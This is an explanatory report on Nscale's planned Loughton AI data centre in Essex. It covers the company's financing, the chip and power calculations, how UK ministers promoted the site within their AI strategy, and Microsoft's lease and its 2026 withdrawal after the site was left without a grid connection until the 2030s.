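# Nscale's Loughton data center and Britain's AI infrastructure plans

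## What Nscale planned to build at Loughton

The Loughton AI Campus is a planned data center in Loughton, an Essex town on the north-eastern edge of London. Its developer is Nscale, a London company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence. Nscale announced the project in January 2025 and said it would open in late 2026. Later in 2025, Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), and ministers made the site a showpiece of their AI plans. By 19 October 2026, Microsoft had pulled out. Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that Nscale had by then learned the site would have no grid connection until the 2030s. Observers disagree about whether the electricity network, the developer or the government's strategy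 is to blame, and about how much the loss matters. Much of that disagreement depends on what Nscale had promised, which is less clear than it appears from the headline numbers.

### The company and its business

Nscale was incorporated in the UK on 29 May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. It grew out of Arkon Energy, an Australian company that ran data centers for cryptocurrency mining in Ohio and Norway. Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, founded Arkon with Nathan Townsend, who also became a director of Nscale. In December 2023 Payne said that Arkon had raised $110m, partly to start an AI cloud service from its Norwegian site. The move from cryptocurrency to AI is unsurprising, since both businesses consist largely of finding cheap electricity and filling buildings with specialized chips. In May 2026 a reorganization put Arkon and Nscale's main holding company under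 a single parent, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026).

Nscale raised $155m from investors in December 2024. In September 2025 it announced a further $1.1bn from a group that included the chipmaker Nvidia, the computer maker Dell and the telecoms company Nokia (Nscale, 2025). Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, led that round and agreed to put in $285m of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). Nscale raised another $2bn in March 2026 at a valuation of $14.6bn, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

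Nscale is better described as a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, in data centers it owns or leases. It has called itself a "hyperscaler", but that word normally means one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. According to the investment research firm Sacra, some of Nscale's customers reserve whole clusters of GPUs by subscription, and others pay by the amount of text that a model processes for them. Sacra also says that Nscale builds its own data centers rather than leasing space, which is only partly right. *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nscale shared four of the five facilities running in September 2026 with other organizations.

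Nscale's profit at Loughton would have depended on keeping the chips rented. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB300, the Nvidia chip later chosen for Loughton, costs the largest cloud companies about $2.31 an hour to own and rents for $5.00 an hour at retail. For 23,040 chips rented all year, those rates come to roughly $470m in costs and $1bn in rent. Nscale's margin would have been narrower, since a smaller owner probably pays more for its equipment and a customer that takes a whole cluster can bargain for less than the retail price. The owner bears most of the cost whether or not anybody rents the chips. At SemiAnalysis's rates, an owner has to rent out each chip for nearly half of all hours to break even.

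This is why a neocloud wants an anchor customer, one whose large, long commitment makes a project worth financing and building. Microsoft was to be the anchor customer at Loughton, or the "anchor tenant", as DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* puts it.

### Five things a project needs at once

A data center of this kind needs land with planning permission, electricity, chips, a committed customer and finance, and each is of little use without the others.

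Lenders to a neocloud rely on future rent for repayment, so they look for a signed customer. Their loans may also cover much more than a building. Nscale arranged a loan of up to $1.2bn for a site in Madison, North Carolina, to cover the GPUs, the network that joins them and the refitting of the site. The company's debt rose from $137.4m at the end of June 2026 to $5.5bn at the end of September, according to Dina (2026), in *Nscale’s IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*. In the first nine months of the year, it lost $1.69bn on revenue of $307.5m.

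Rijo reports that Nscale's largest contract, worth up to $44.6bn with the AI developer Anthropic, still had no committed financing when the company filed its share prospectus in September 2026. By November Nscale had $105.8bn of active and signed contracts, but only $6.4bn were active, and the rest depended on construction that was still to be done.

Getting chips is a separate problem. Nvidia supplies Nscale and owns shares in it, and in September 2026 it committed $2bn to the company's convertible financing, a form of debt that can turn into shares. But Dina notes that Nvidia has no obligation to give Nscale priority when it allocates chips. A developer therefore has to order well ahead and have a building ready when the chips arrive. GPUs lose value as newer generations come out, so a cluster that sits in a warehouse for two years loses a good part of the time in which it could earn money.

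The rest of the timetable depends on land and electricity. A conventional data center takes 24 to 36 months to build, while prefabricated modules take only months to install. Nscale bought Kontena, which makes such modules, in 2024 and planned to use both methods at Loughton. Modules can shorten construction, but they do not change when the network company can supply power. Money does not help much either, as Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* points out, using Loughton as its example.

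### The plan as announced, and how it changed

Nscale (2025) announced the project on 13 January 2025, as part of a plan to invest $2.5bn, or about £2bn, in British data centers over three years. It had bought a site at Loughton, its first in the UK. The site was "equipped to support 50MW" of computing, and Nscale could raise the power allocation to 90 MW. The industry measures data centers in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, because electricity limits how much equipment a building can hold more than floor space does.

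Eight months later, on 16 September 2025, Nscale (2025) published a second specification, this time with Microsoft attached.

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 50 MW, rising to 90 MW | 50 MW, rising to 90 MW |
| Chips | Up to 45,000 Nvidia GB200 | 23,040 Nvidia GB300 at first |
| Timing | Site live in the last quarter of 2026 | Chips delivered in the first quarter of 2027 |
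| Intended users | UK industry, researchers and enterprises | Microsoft's Azure cloud services |
| Jobs | 500 in construction, 250 in operation | No figure for Loughton |

The number of chips appeared to fall by almost half, from 45,000 in January to 23,040 in September, while the power stayed the same. The newer GB300 is more powerful, but that explains little of the drop. The two numbers probably describe different stages of the project. The January figure was a maximum, and the September figure was for the initial installation. The maximum works out to 500 chips per megawatt at 90 MW, and the initial installation to 461 at 50 MW. Those ratios are close enough to suggest that Nscale did not shrink the first stage. It had led with the larger number in January without making clear that 50 MW could not support it.

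The intended users changed more. In January Nscale had talked about providing secure, sovereign computing for British institutions and helping AI startups. By September the first 23,040 chips were meant to serve Microsoft's Azure, which British organizations could use as Microsoft customers. The schedule also slipped, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the first date was for opening the site and the second was for delivering the chips. As late as March 2026, Computer Weekly still gave the last quarter of 2026 as the opening date.

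The £2bn investment Nscale announced in January 2025 was for the UK as a whole. Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* reported it that way at the time, and Nscale's plans included several modular data centers in Britain outside Loughton. Ingham and Data Centre Review both attribute the £2bn to Loughton alone, which is how the project became known. Neither of Nscale's two announcements gave a separate figure for Loughton.

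A finished Loughton could plausibly have absorbed the whole amount, using the North Carolina loan as a rough guide. That loan was up to $1.2bn for up to 40 MW, or about $30m per megawatt with chips included. At that rate, the first 50 MW at Loughton would cost $1.5bn and the full 90 MW about $2.7bn, which is close to £2bn at recent exchange rates. It is much harder to believe that the same budget would cover Loughton and several other sites, unless customers or lenders were to pay for the chips separately.

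In the September announcement, Nscale spoke of deploying up to 58,640 GPUs in the UK. That total included 23,040 at Loughton, 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia, and 31,000 for Stargate UK, a joint project with Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The 31,000 was an upper limit that OpenAI might reach "over time"; initially, OpenAI had agreed only to explore taking up to 8,000. Loughton therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the total, and a much larger share of the GPUs that had a customer.

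The first stage of Loughton alone would have nearly doubled the number of GPUs Nscale had deployed. By September 2026 the company had about 25,000 across all its sites, according to Deutscher.

### Would 23,040 chips fit within 50 MW?

Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly as a complete rack, a cabinet in which the chips work almost as a single machine. Supermicro (2025), which makes servers, lists 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors in each rack. The 23,040 GPUs in Nscale's announcement would therefore fill exactly 320 racks.

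The computer maker Lenovo specifies 118 kilowatts (kW) of liquid-cooled power and 18 kW of air-cooled power for its version of the rack, or 136 kW in total. The GPUs account for most of it: at the 1,400 watts per chip that SemiAnalysis gives, 72 of them draw about 101 kW. The other 35 kW goes to the conventional processors, the switches and the rest of the rack's equipment. For the whole installation the sum is:

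320 racks × 136 kW = 43,520 kW, or about 43.5 MW.

That leaves 6.5 MW out of 50 for everything outside the racks, including pumps, chillers, storage and losses in the electrical equipment. This allowance is about 15% of what the racks draw, which is small but workable for a liquid-cooled building. Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, designs for a higher draw of up to 142 kW a rack, according to ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). At that level the racks need 45.4 MW and the allowance falls to 4.6 MW.

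Nvidia's power planning figure for the older GB200 provides a check on both chip counts. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* sets aside 1.2 MW for each standard block of racks, and a block holds eight racks, according to Newsom's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture*. Loughton's 320 racks would make 40 blocks and need 48 MW. The 45,000 chips in the January announcement would fill 625 racks and need about 94 MW. This indicates that the larger number belonged to the 90 MW stage, though it would slightly exceed even that capacity.

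These figures are all design maximums, and a working cluster will often draw less, but a developer still has to secure enough supply for the peaks. Based on those peaks, the September plan's 50 MW was about the right amount of power for 23,040 GB300s, with little to spare.

### What "largest" and "50 MW" referred to

Nscale said Loughton would be the "UK's largest AI supercomputer when it goes live". The claim was based on the number of chips. Supercomputer rankings traditionally use measured speed on a standard calculation, but Nscale published no measured or projected speed for Loughton. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the country's largest supercomputer as having more than 23,000 GPUs, and the supercomputing specialist Lockwood also lists the project by chip count in *microsoft supercomputers*. The industry normally uses the term this way. Nvidia, for example, calls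 a group of GB300 racks that Microsoft built for OpenAI a "supercomputing cluster".

Loughton was also the "largest" only if that meant the largest machine at a single site. Stargate UK might eventually have had 31,000 GPUs across several sites, more than Loughton's first stage. The comparison was also only with Britain; Nscale was planning about 52,000 GB300s for Microsoft at Narvik in Norway and 104,000 at a site in Texas.

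Nscale's megawatt figures could refer to IT load, which is the power drawn by the computers alone, or to total supply, which also covers cooling and other building needs. Nscale's phrase in September, "50MW of AI capacity", sounds like IT load, and 320 racks with their storage and networking would easily use that much. In October 2025, however, Nscale (2025) called Loughton a "50MW facility", which could equally mean the whole building. The larger figure, 90 MW, is probably total supply, since Nscale referred in January to a "power allocation" of up to 90 MW and Data Centre Review describes a 90 MW grid connection.

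Nscale's figures for its other sites do not resolve the matter, because they do not seem to have been calculated the same way. The numbers that Computer Weekly collected in March 2026 work out at 2.25 kW per GPU in Texas, close to Loughton's 2.17, but about 3.3 kW in Iceland and 1.6 kW at Sines in Portugal. The Portuguese figure is lower than the 1.9 kW per GPU that Lenovo's racks require, excluding cooling outside the rack. Nscale has also not always distinguished clearly between present and future capacity. In January 2025 it described a 60 MW data center in Norway as its own, but 14 months later Computer Weekly listed its Glomfjord site, apparently the same one, at 30 MW with 60 MW planned.

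Most likely, 50 MW was the approximate size of the first computing installation and 90 MW was the most electricity the site could draw for all purposes. If 90 MW was instead the IT load, the same 15% allowance for cooling and losses would bring total demand to about 104 MW, and any replacement for the missing grid supply would have to be larger.

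## How the government made Loughton part of its AI plans

Nscale announced Loughton on 13 January 2025, the day the UK government adopted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* as its national AI strategy, and ministers presented the project as an early success. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote the plan, which makes 50 recommendations. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had asked him for a review within days of taking office in July 2024. Clifford argued that Britain should build AI as well as use it, and that this would take world-class computing infrastructure.

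In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) launched the plan and accepted all 50 of its recommendations. The state would increase its own computing power twentyfold. Private developers would get faster planning decisions, new AI Growth Zones and grid connections "at speed". Starmer said everyone knew how big a challenge access to power was, and this problem later held up Loughton.

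### The January pledges

According to the UK government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), three companies had committed £14bn and 13,250 jobs. Vantage Data Centers, which was developing a large campus in Wales, planned to invest over £12bn and create over 11,500 jobs. Kyndryl, an IT services company, planned to create up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool. The third company was Nscale, with its $2.5bn plan. In his speech, Starmer said the £14bn was made up of £12bn from Vantage and £2bn from Nscale, so Kyndryl contributed only jobs.

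The release has no separate jobs figure for Nscale, but subtracting the other two companies' jobs from the total leaves 750. That matches the 500 construction jobs and 250 permanent ones in Nscale's own announcement. Two days later, the UK government's *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment* listed more than 750 construction jobs and a further 250 permanent ones. Somebody probably mistook the total for the construction figure and then added the permanent jobs again. Even 250 permanent jobs looks high for a site of Loughton's size. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* cites a proposed £10bn campus in Northumberland that is expected to employ 400 people on site.

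The government also said in the launch release that Nscale had signed a contract to build the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre" at Loughton by 2026. The phrase has been used to describe the project ever since, and news reports, including BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), have credited it to Starmer. He may have used it elsewhere, but in the release it appears outside the passage that quotes him, and his speech that day mentioned Nscale's £2bn but not Loughton.

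The government did not name the other party to the contract or say whether the site had an electricity supply. In a note at the end of the 15 January release, it said that some of Vantage's investment was "subject to planning permission and agreed connection timelines". It attached no such condition to Loughton, which it expected to be running in late 2026.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also gave Nscale an endorsement for its own publicity. He called the company's investment a sign of "real confidence in our blueprint", according to Data Centre Solutions' *AI hyperscaler, Nscale, to invest $2.5 billion in the UK*.

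### What ministers meant by "sovereign"

The law firm Wiggin summarizes the definition of sovereign compute in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* as computing power "owned and/or allocated by the public sector", and TechRadar's *The AI opportunity action plan* defines it almost identically. Loughton did not meet this definition, because a private company was to own it and no public body was to decide who used it. Ministers used the same strict meaning in their formal response to the plan, where they described public investment in "sovereign compute" as a complement to more than £25bn of private spending on data centers. In January 2025 the government was therefore using "sovereign" in two senses.

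Six months later the government adopted a looser definition. The *UK Compute Roadmap*, a policy paper of July 2025, defines sovereignty as being able to "act independently and effectively where it matters most". Ministers wanted computing capacity that was physically in Britain and aligned with national goals, but they ruled out self-sufficiency as an aim. Loughton would have met the location requirement. It is less clear whether it would have met the others, which include the ability to direct computing power to national priorities. The government had no right to direct the use of Nscale's chips, and once Microsoft had agreed to lease them, Microsoft would largely have decided how they were used.

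By September 2025 ministers were calling Loughton "the UK's largest AI supercomputer" and had dropped the word "sovereign", which they still used for Stargate UK. Whatever the reason for the change, the new label described the project more accurately.

### The Compute Roadmap's targets

The Roadmap set separate goals for public and private computing. The government committed up to £2bn to public computing by 2030. Over £1bn of that was for the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded machines for researchers, startups and public bodies. Its capacity was to grow from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS", where one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. Up to £750m more was for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

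Public machines would still supply only a small share of the country's computing power, and ministers expected private companies to build the rest. The government forecast that Britain would need at least 6 GW of data center capacity suitable for AI by 2030, but nobody had committed to building that much. It was three times the capacity of all Britain's data centers in 2025. To help meet that need, the government wanted a core group of sites that could each serve at least 500 MW by 2030, with at least one growth zone above 1 GW.

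Loughton's first 50 MW would have supplied less than 1% of the 6 GW, and the full 90 MW only 1.5%. Its political value probably came from its timing. It had a named builder and was due to open in 2026, while the large sites were planned for 2030. In July 2025 the government was still hoping to start developing the first of those by the end of the year.

### Growth zones, and why Loughton was outside them

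An AI Growth Zone is an area that the government has selected for large data centers. The government announced the first, at Culham in Oxfordshire, with the Action Plan. In February 2025 it invited local and regional authorities to bid for others, according to Computer Weekly. By early January 2026 it had confirmed four after formal applications: Culham, the North East of England, North Wales and South Wales. Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, gave Parliament that list in *AI Growth Zones*. Lanarkshire in Scotland became the fifth later that month, when the government reported to Parliament on the plan's first year.

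None of the five zones is in Essex, so Loughton never had zone status. Its 90 MW would also have been far below the 500 MW that ministers wanted from their main sites.

The distinction matters because the government channeled most of its practical help through the zones. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, a policy paper the UK government published in November 2025, sets out the terms and identifies timely grid connections as the "single biggest blocker" to establishing zones. Ministers proposed that zones could get priority for capacity released when projects dropped out of the connection queue, and that network companies could hold capacity for a zone at a particular connection point before a developer was ready to use it. The government was also exploring ways for developers to build their own high-voltage lines and substations where that would be quicker than waiting for the network company.

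Every data center project in a zone also qualified for the Connections Accelerator Service, which offers engineering help with delayed connections. Ministers estimated that the whole package could bring power to a site up to five years sooner.

The zones also had financial benefits. Each would get up to £5m at first for local skills and AI adoption, and English councils could keep all the growth in business rates, a property tax, for 25 years. Two state-backed financiers, the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, would consider investing in zone projects. From April 2027 data centers in some zones would get electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. A zone in Essex would have had no discount. Ministers chose the three regions because new demand there can use wind power that the grid cannot carry south.

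Zone status probably would not have kept Loughton on its original schedule. When the government published the package, the site was due to open in about a year, but the new queue rules still needed changes to industry codes and licenses, and the accelerator service had not started its pilot. Priority in the queue might have helped the site meet a later opening date, but only if the area had capacity to reallocate.

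### The state visit and the Tech Prosperity Deal

Loughton was most prominent in September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain. The two governments agreed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a pact on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and a group of mostly American companies announced British investments alongside it. The UK government put the total investment at £31bn in *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, published on 16 September.

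The release says "British firm Nscale" would deploy up to 60,000 Nvidia GPUs, half of the 120,000 that Nvidia and its partners planned for the UK. That figure is Nscale's own total rounded up, and more than half of it depended on OpenAI. Nscale would also work with Microsoft to deliver the supercomputer at Loughton. Starmer called the deal "a generational step change" in relations with the United States. Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, called it a vote of confidence in British AI. Starmer had asked in January whether Britain would be an "AI maker or AI taker", and Nscale's Josh Payne said the company showed how Britain could be "makers, not takers" of AI.

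Another government release that day, *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*, announced the North East growth zone, made up of sites at Blyth and at Cobalt Park near Newcastle. The release mentions Nscale because Stargate UK was expected to place some of its chips at Cobalt Park. Payne's quotation in it also refers to the supercomputer planned with Microsoft. That supercomputer was planned for Loughton, some 250 miles away and outside the zone, though a reader could easily have concluded that it was part of the zone.

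The deal between the two governments committed neither of them to Loughton. On AI, they agreed to work together on research in areas such as drug discovery, space missions and AI security. The supercomputer depended on a commercial agreement between Microsoft and Nscale. Ministers still presented the companies' investments as results of the pact, and Narayan included Loughton when describing the American commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government signs US partnership to deliver Europe’s largest AI factory*.

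### What the state actually gave

In the January and September releases, ministers offered Loughton no grant, loan or guarantee. Their answers in Parliament also suggest that they offered none. In June 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what financial assistance the government was providing for building AI data centers. Vallance (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government was removing barriers through planning changes, power reforms and growth zones, and referred to a Spending Review settlement of over £2bn. In December 2025 Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Centres*, cited the £5m for each growth zone when asked how taxpayer support for AI data centers would benefit the public.

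In the UK government's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures 300 million investment*, ministers said they had used the National Wealth Fund to unlock private finance for the zone. They announced no similar financial backing for Loughton.

There is no sign that the government gave Loughton special treatment on electricity or planning either. It reserved its main power measures for growth zones and other "strategically important projects". Loughton might have qualified as such a project, but ministers never announced that it had. Most data centers get planning permission through the ordinary local process, and ministers did not mention intervening when they promoted Loughton. Like any other data center, Loughton could have benefited from general reforms.

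The government did not promise to buy computing power from Loughton, though its policy allowed it to. Under the Roadmap, the AI Research Resource would combine purpose-built machines with capacity from commercial cloud companies, and the government wanted partnerships with private operators. If the government had reserved some of Loughton's chips for British researchers, that part of the site would have met the Action Plan's definition of sovereign computing, and Nscale would have gained a second customer.

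This section relies on published documents, and officials may have helped in ways they did not disclose. In *Nscale*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government "engages regularly with the sector to support build out". If officials did help with the connection, the site still did not get one in time.

Nscale clearly received the government's endorsement, which has some value to a young company that needs investors, customers and lenders. Nscale was less than eight months old when ministers first promoted it. Computer Weekly noted that the company announced its $1.1bn funding round about a week after the state visit. But investors would have been negotiating a round of that size well before then, and the contract with Microsoft was a better reason to invest than a press release.

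### How ministers counted the pledges

The government added Nscale's investment to a running national total, which it described differently from one occasion to the next.

| Date | Total | What the government said it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | £39bn | AI investment since July 2024 |
| July 2025 | £44bn | Private investment in AI data centers over 12 months |
| 16 September 2025 | £44bn plus £31bn | AI and technology investment under this government, plus the new pledges |
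| 13 November 2025 | Over £70bn | AI infrastructure investment over 12 months |

The £39bn was the £14bn from the January launch plus an earlier £25bn. Officials divided it by the number of days since the government took office and reported that £200m a day had been "funnelled into" British AI. The arithmetic is right, but the result is the average amount announced per day. Nscale was to invest its money over three years, and Vantage expected to create its construction jobs over a decade. Officials also said the Action Plan had prompted the £14bn, although the companies' pledges were already in the release that launched the plan.

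The November figure is difficult to reconcile with the others. In a statement republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers claimed over £70bn in 12 months. The original £25bn dated from an investment summit in October 2024 or earlier, so it was more than 12 months old. Without it, September's £75bn falls to £50bn. Either companies had pledged another £20bn in two months, or ministers were using "12 months" loosely.

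"Infrastructure" was also a loose term. The pledges itemized in September total about £31.4bn. Microsoft's £22bn, the largest, covered operating costs as well as construction, and Google's £5bn included research and engineering.

The national total may have included Loughton twice. Nscale's £2bn, which covered the site, was part of the January sum. The September list has no separate amount for Nscale, but Microsoft's pledge included the supercomputer the two companies planned to build together. If Microsoft was counting its future payments to Nscale, the total included both the cost of building Loughton and the rent that would have repaid it. The government did not publish a breakdown that would show whether this happened.

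The government has also not shown that anyone checked Nscale's plans before ministers promoted them. In March 2026 an MP asked what due diligence the technology department had carried out before announcing the $2.5bn. Narayan answered that delivery and commercial plans were "for the lead private sector investor to confirm", and gave the same answer, word for word, when asked whether a formal contract had been signed for the construction of Loughton. The government had announced fourteen months earlier that Nscale had signed one.

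Narayan gave more detail about CoreWeave, an American neocloud. In *CoreWeave*, published on the same day as the answer about Loughton's contract, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the company had announced £2.5bn of British investment, including £1.5bn for Lanarkshire. These were the company's announced figures, so the answer does not show that officials had audited CoreWeave. The department may have examined Nscale's plans in private and regarded the results as commercially confidential. But if it had confirmed that Loughton had a builder, a site and a realistic date for power, a minister could have said so without revealing any terms.

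## How Microsoft joined the project and left it

Microsoft announced its part in the Loughton project on 16 September 2025, the day before President Trump's state visit, as part of a much larger investment in Britain. Thirteen months later it confirmed that it had left. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has published their agreement, so its likely terms have to be inferred from the companies' announcements, reports of Nscale's share prospectus and the usual terms of such contracts.

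### The $30bn pledge

Microsoft promised to invest $30bn in the UK from 2025 through 2028, which it called its largest financial commitment to the country. Of this, $15bn was capital spending on cloud and AI infrastructure. Microsoft said the money would allow it and Nscale to build Britain's largest supercomputer, with over 23,000 Nvidia GPUs. It also planned to use the capital to expand its data centers for customers such as Barclays and the National Health Service.

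The other half was for running the British business, including a workforce of 6,000 whose jobs range from AI research and making games to sales and customer support. Fortune (2025) gave slightly more exact figures of $15.5bn for capital investment and $15.1bn for operations.

Much of the pledge was therefore money that Microsoft would have spent anyway to stay in business in Britain. Microsoft also announced the pledge more than eight months into the first of the four years it covered. Briefly's *Microsoft trumps Google with $30 billion investment in the UK* quotes Microsoft as saying that the total "includes the data centers we have today" and their expansion, and that the company would be "good for every cent".

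Microsoft did not say how much of the $15bn was for Loughton. It said that an investment of this size depended considerably on the government's work to reform planning and increase electricity capacity.

### Who would have owned the chips

News reports describe Microsoft's role at Loughton in two ways. According to Ingham, the BBC reported that Microsoft had said it would "fund" the supercomputer. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by BNN Bloomberg, wrote that Microsoft had agreed to lease computing capacity from Nscale. The Telegraph, which broke the story of the withdrawal, also described a rental agreement, according to *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026).

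Nscale, or a subsidiary set up for the purpose, would almost certainly have owned the 23,040 chips at Loughton and leased them to Microsoft. In October 2025 Nscale announced an expanded deal with Microsoft, covering sites in Norway, Portugal and Texas as well as Loughton. It said the Loughton chips would "power Microsoft Azure services", and it described what Microsoft would receive in Texas and Portugal as "infrastructure services" (Nscale, 2025). A company that sells a service normally keeps the equipment. Nscale has also taken out a $1.4bn loan backed by GPUs to pay for clusters in several European locations, and a borrower can normally pledge only what it owns.

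"Fund" suggests that Microsoft was putting up money for construction, which neither company announced. The word is still partly accurate, because Microsoft's rent would have repaid much of the cost. Accounting rules also treat some long leases much like purchases, so Microsoft could have counted the machine as capital spending without buying it. As a tenant, Microsoft could leave without abandoning anything it owned. Nscale lost the future rent and the chance to borrow against it.

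It is less clear how firm the agreement was. In October 2025 Nscale still referred to Loughton as "plans" that the new deal built on, but it also said the two companies would contract across four countries, and there are only three without the UK. The number of chips also suggests that the deal included Loughton. Nscale advertised a total of about 200,000, and the sites add up to 191,600 with Loughton but only 168,600 without it. Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Aker, the Norwegian investor in Nscale, later called the loss a "minor contract". So there was probably a signed contract, or at least something binding enough that Microsoft had to terminate it.

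Nscale's announcements are not a fully reliable guide to what it had signed. On 5 November 2026 it corrected its October 2025 announcement, withdrawing a statement that Microsoft held an option on a second phase in Texas. At about the same time, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty* (Lee, 2026) relayed a report that Microsoft had decided not to use such an option.

### What the lease was probably worth

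Neither company has disclosed the rent, but a rough estimate is possible. Wheatley gives a reported value of $24bn for the contract covering all four sites. Spread over 191,600 chips, that is about $125,000 per chip:

23,040 chips × $125,000 = $2.9bn for Loughton.

Nscale's contracts run for 5.7 years on average, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. Over that term, Loughton would have brought in about $500m a year, or $2.50 per chip per hour.

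This assumes that Microsoft was paying the same price at every site and that its leases were of average length. It may well have agreed to pay more at Loughton, because British electricity is expensive. But $2.50 is half the retail price and only slightly above SemiAnalysis's estimate of the ownership cost, $2.31. If the $2.50 figure is anywhere near right, Nscale had accepted a thin margin in return for a large and reliable tenant.

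### What an anchor customer's contract does

A contract like this mainly gives the developer predictable income. Large computing leases are often "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the rent whether or not it uses the chips. The developer then doesn't have to worry about finding enough customers each month, or about rental prices falling as newer chips come out. It still has to deliver on time and keep the machines running.

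That income makes borrowing possible. Nscale was losing money and was little more than a year old when it announced the Microsoft agreement, so few lenders would have lent it $1bn or more based on its own finances. A lender that expects to be repaid from Microsoft's rent is relying largely on Microsoft's ability to pay, which is excellent. Judging by the North Carolina loan, the first 50 MW at Loughton would have cost about $1.5bn. Rent of $500m a year would have covered that in three years, or rather longer after running costs and interest.

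The $1.4bn loan is a delayed draw term loan, which means the lender commits the full amount at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as needed. Lenders usually attach conditions to each stage, commonly including a signed customer. If the customer leaves before the chips arrive, the developer may be unable to draw the money to buy them.

Signed contracts also help a company raise money from shareholders long before it delivers anything. Dina's *Nscale targets a US IPO on a $51bn contract backlog* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Nscale was promoting $51bn of contracted revenue it had yet to earn. By the end of that month the total had reached $103.4bn, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). An anchor customer also gives a developer credibility, which Sacra sees as a benefit of OpenAI's role at Nscale's Stargate project in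 Norway.

In exchange, the customer wants the capacity by a certain date. A typical contract sets a target delivery date and a later "long-stop" date. If the developer misses the target, the customer may get a discount or compensation. If it also misses the long-stop date, the customer can cancel, usually without a penalty, and may recover any deposit. Customers insist on these terms because they have to plan their own services around the capacity.

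Loughton was due to get electricity by the end of 2026, according to Ingham, and the chips were to follow in the first quarter of 2027. With no grid supply before 2030, Microsoft would have waited nearly three years longer than planned, or about half the length of an average Nscale contract. A customer with Microsoft's bargaining power is unlikely to have signed a lease that required it to wait that long, so Microsoft probably had the right to leave at little or no cost. This is an inference from ordinary practice, and the actual terms could have been different.

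### Nscale's listing prospectus

Those terms are most likely to appear in the prospectus for Nscale's planned listing on the New York Stock Exchange. Nscale filed it publicly on 18 September 2026, a month before the withdrawal became known. Rijo reports that Nscale first submitted a confidential draft in February and amended it three times, and that the public version contains the terms of the company's largest customer contracts.

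Most of those terms concern agreements far bigger than Loughton. Nscale's contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic were together worth up to $88.4bn, or 85% of its total. In a passage quoted by AFP, Nscale warned investors that much of its committed revenue came from "a limited number of customers with large contracts".

No exit terms for Loughton have come to light. Dina and EconoTimes both drew on the prospectus when they covered Microsoft's withdrawal, but neither reported a termination clause for the site or said whether the $103.4bn included it. Nscale may not have had to describe the lease separately. American rules require a company to disclose the contracts on which its business substantially depends, and a $2.9bn lease would have been less than 3% of Nscale's total. The rules also let companies black out some commercially sensitive details.

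Nscale has since amended the filing. EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) reported on 13 November that the new version had updated financial estimates but still no share price range. The company's contract total was then $105.8bn, $2.4bn more than at the end of August, so it does not show the loss of Loughton. New contracts may have outweighed the loss, Nscale may never have counted the site, or it may have calculated the newer total before Microsoft left.

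### The withdrawal in October 2026

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 18 October 2026 that Microsoft had terminated the agreement. Bloomberg and Reuters followed, citing the Telegraph. The Telegraph did not explain why Microsoft had left, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Microsoft did not comment to the Telegraph and did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. It declined to comment to Reuters, which did not identify a reason either, as EconoTimes noted.

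On Monday 19 October, the BBC reported that it understood Microsoft had ended its involvement, and Microsoft again declined to comment. Until then, most outlets covering the story had repeated the Telegraph's account without independent reporting.

Microsoft confirmed later that day that it had left the project. A spokesperson said that "this decision relates to a single site" and that the company remained "committed to our partnership with Nscale", according to AFP. The statement showed that Microsoft wanted to limit the damage to Nscale, which was trying to sell shares to the public and expected a large part of its future revenue to come from Microsoft.

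Nscale had already replied through the Telegraph that its relationship with Microsoft was "strong and long-term" and that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue" did not affect their other contracts. It said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking into other power sources for the site and other places to expand in the UK.

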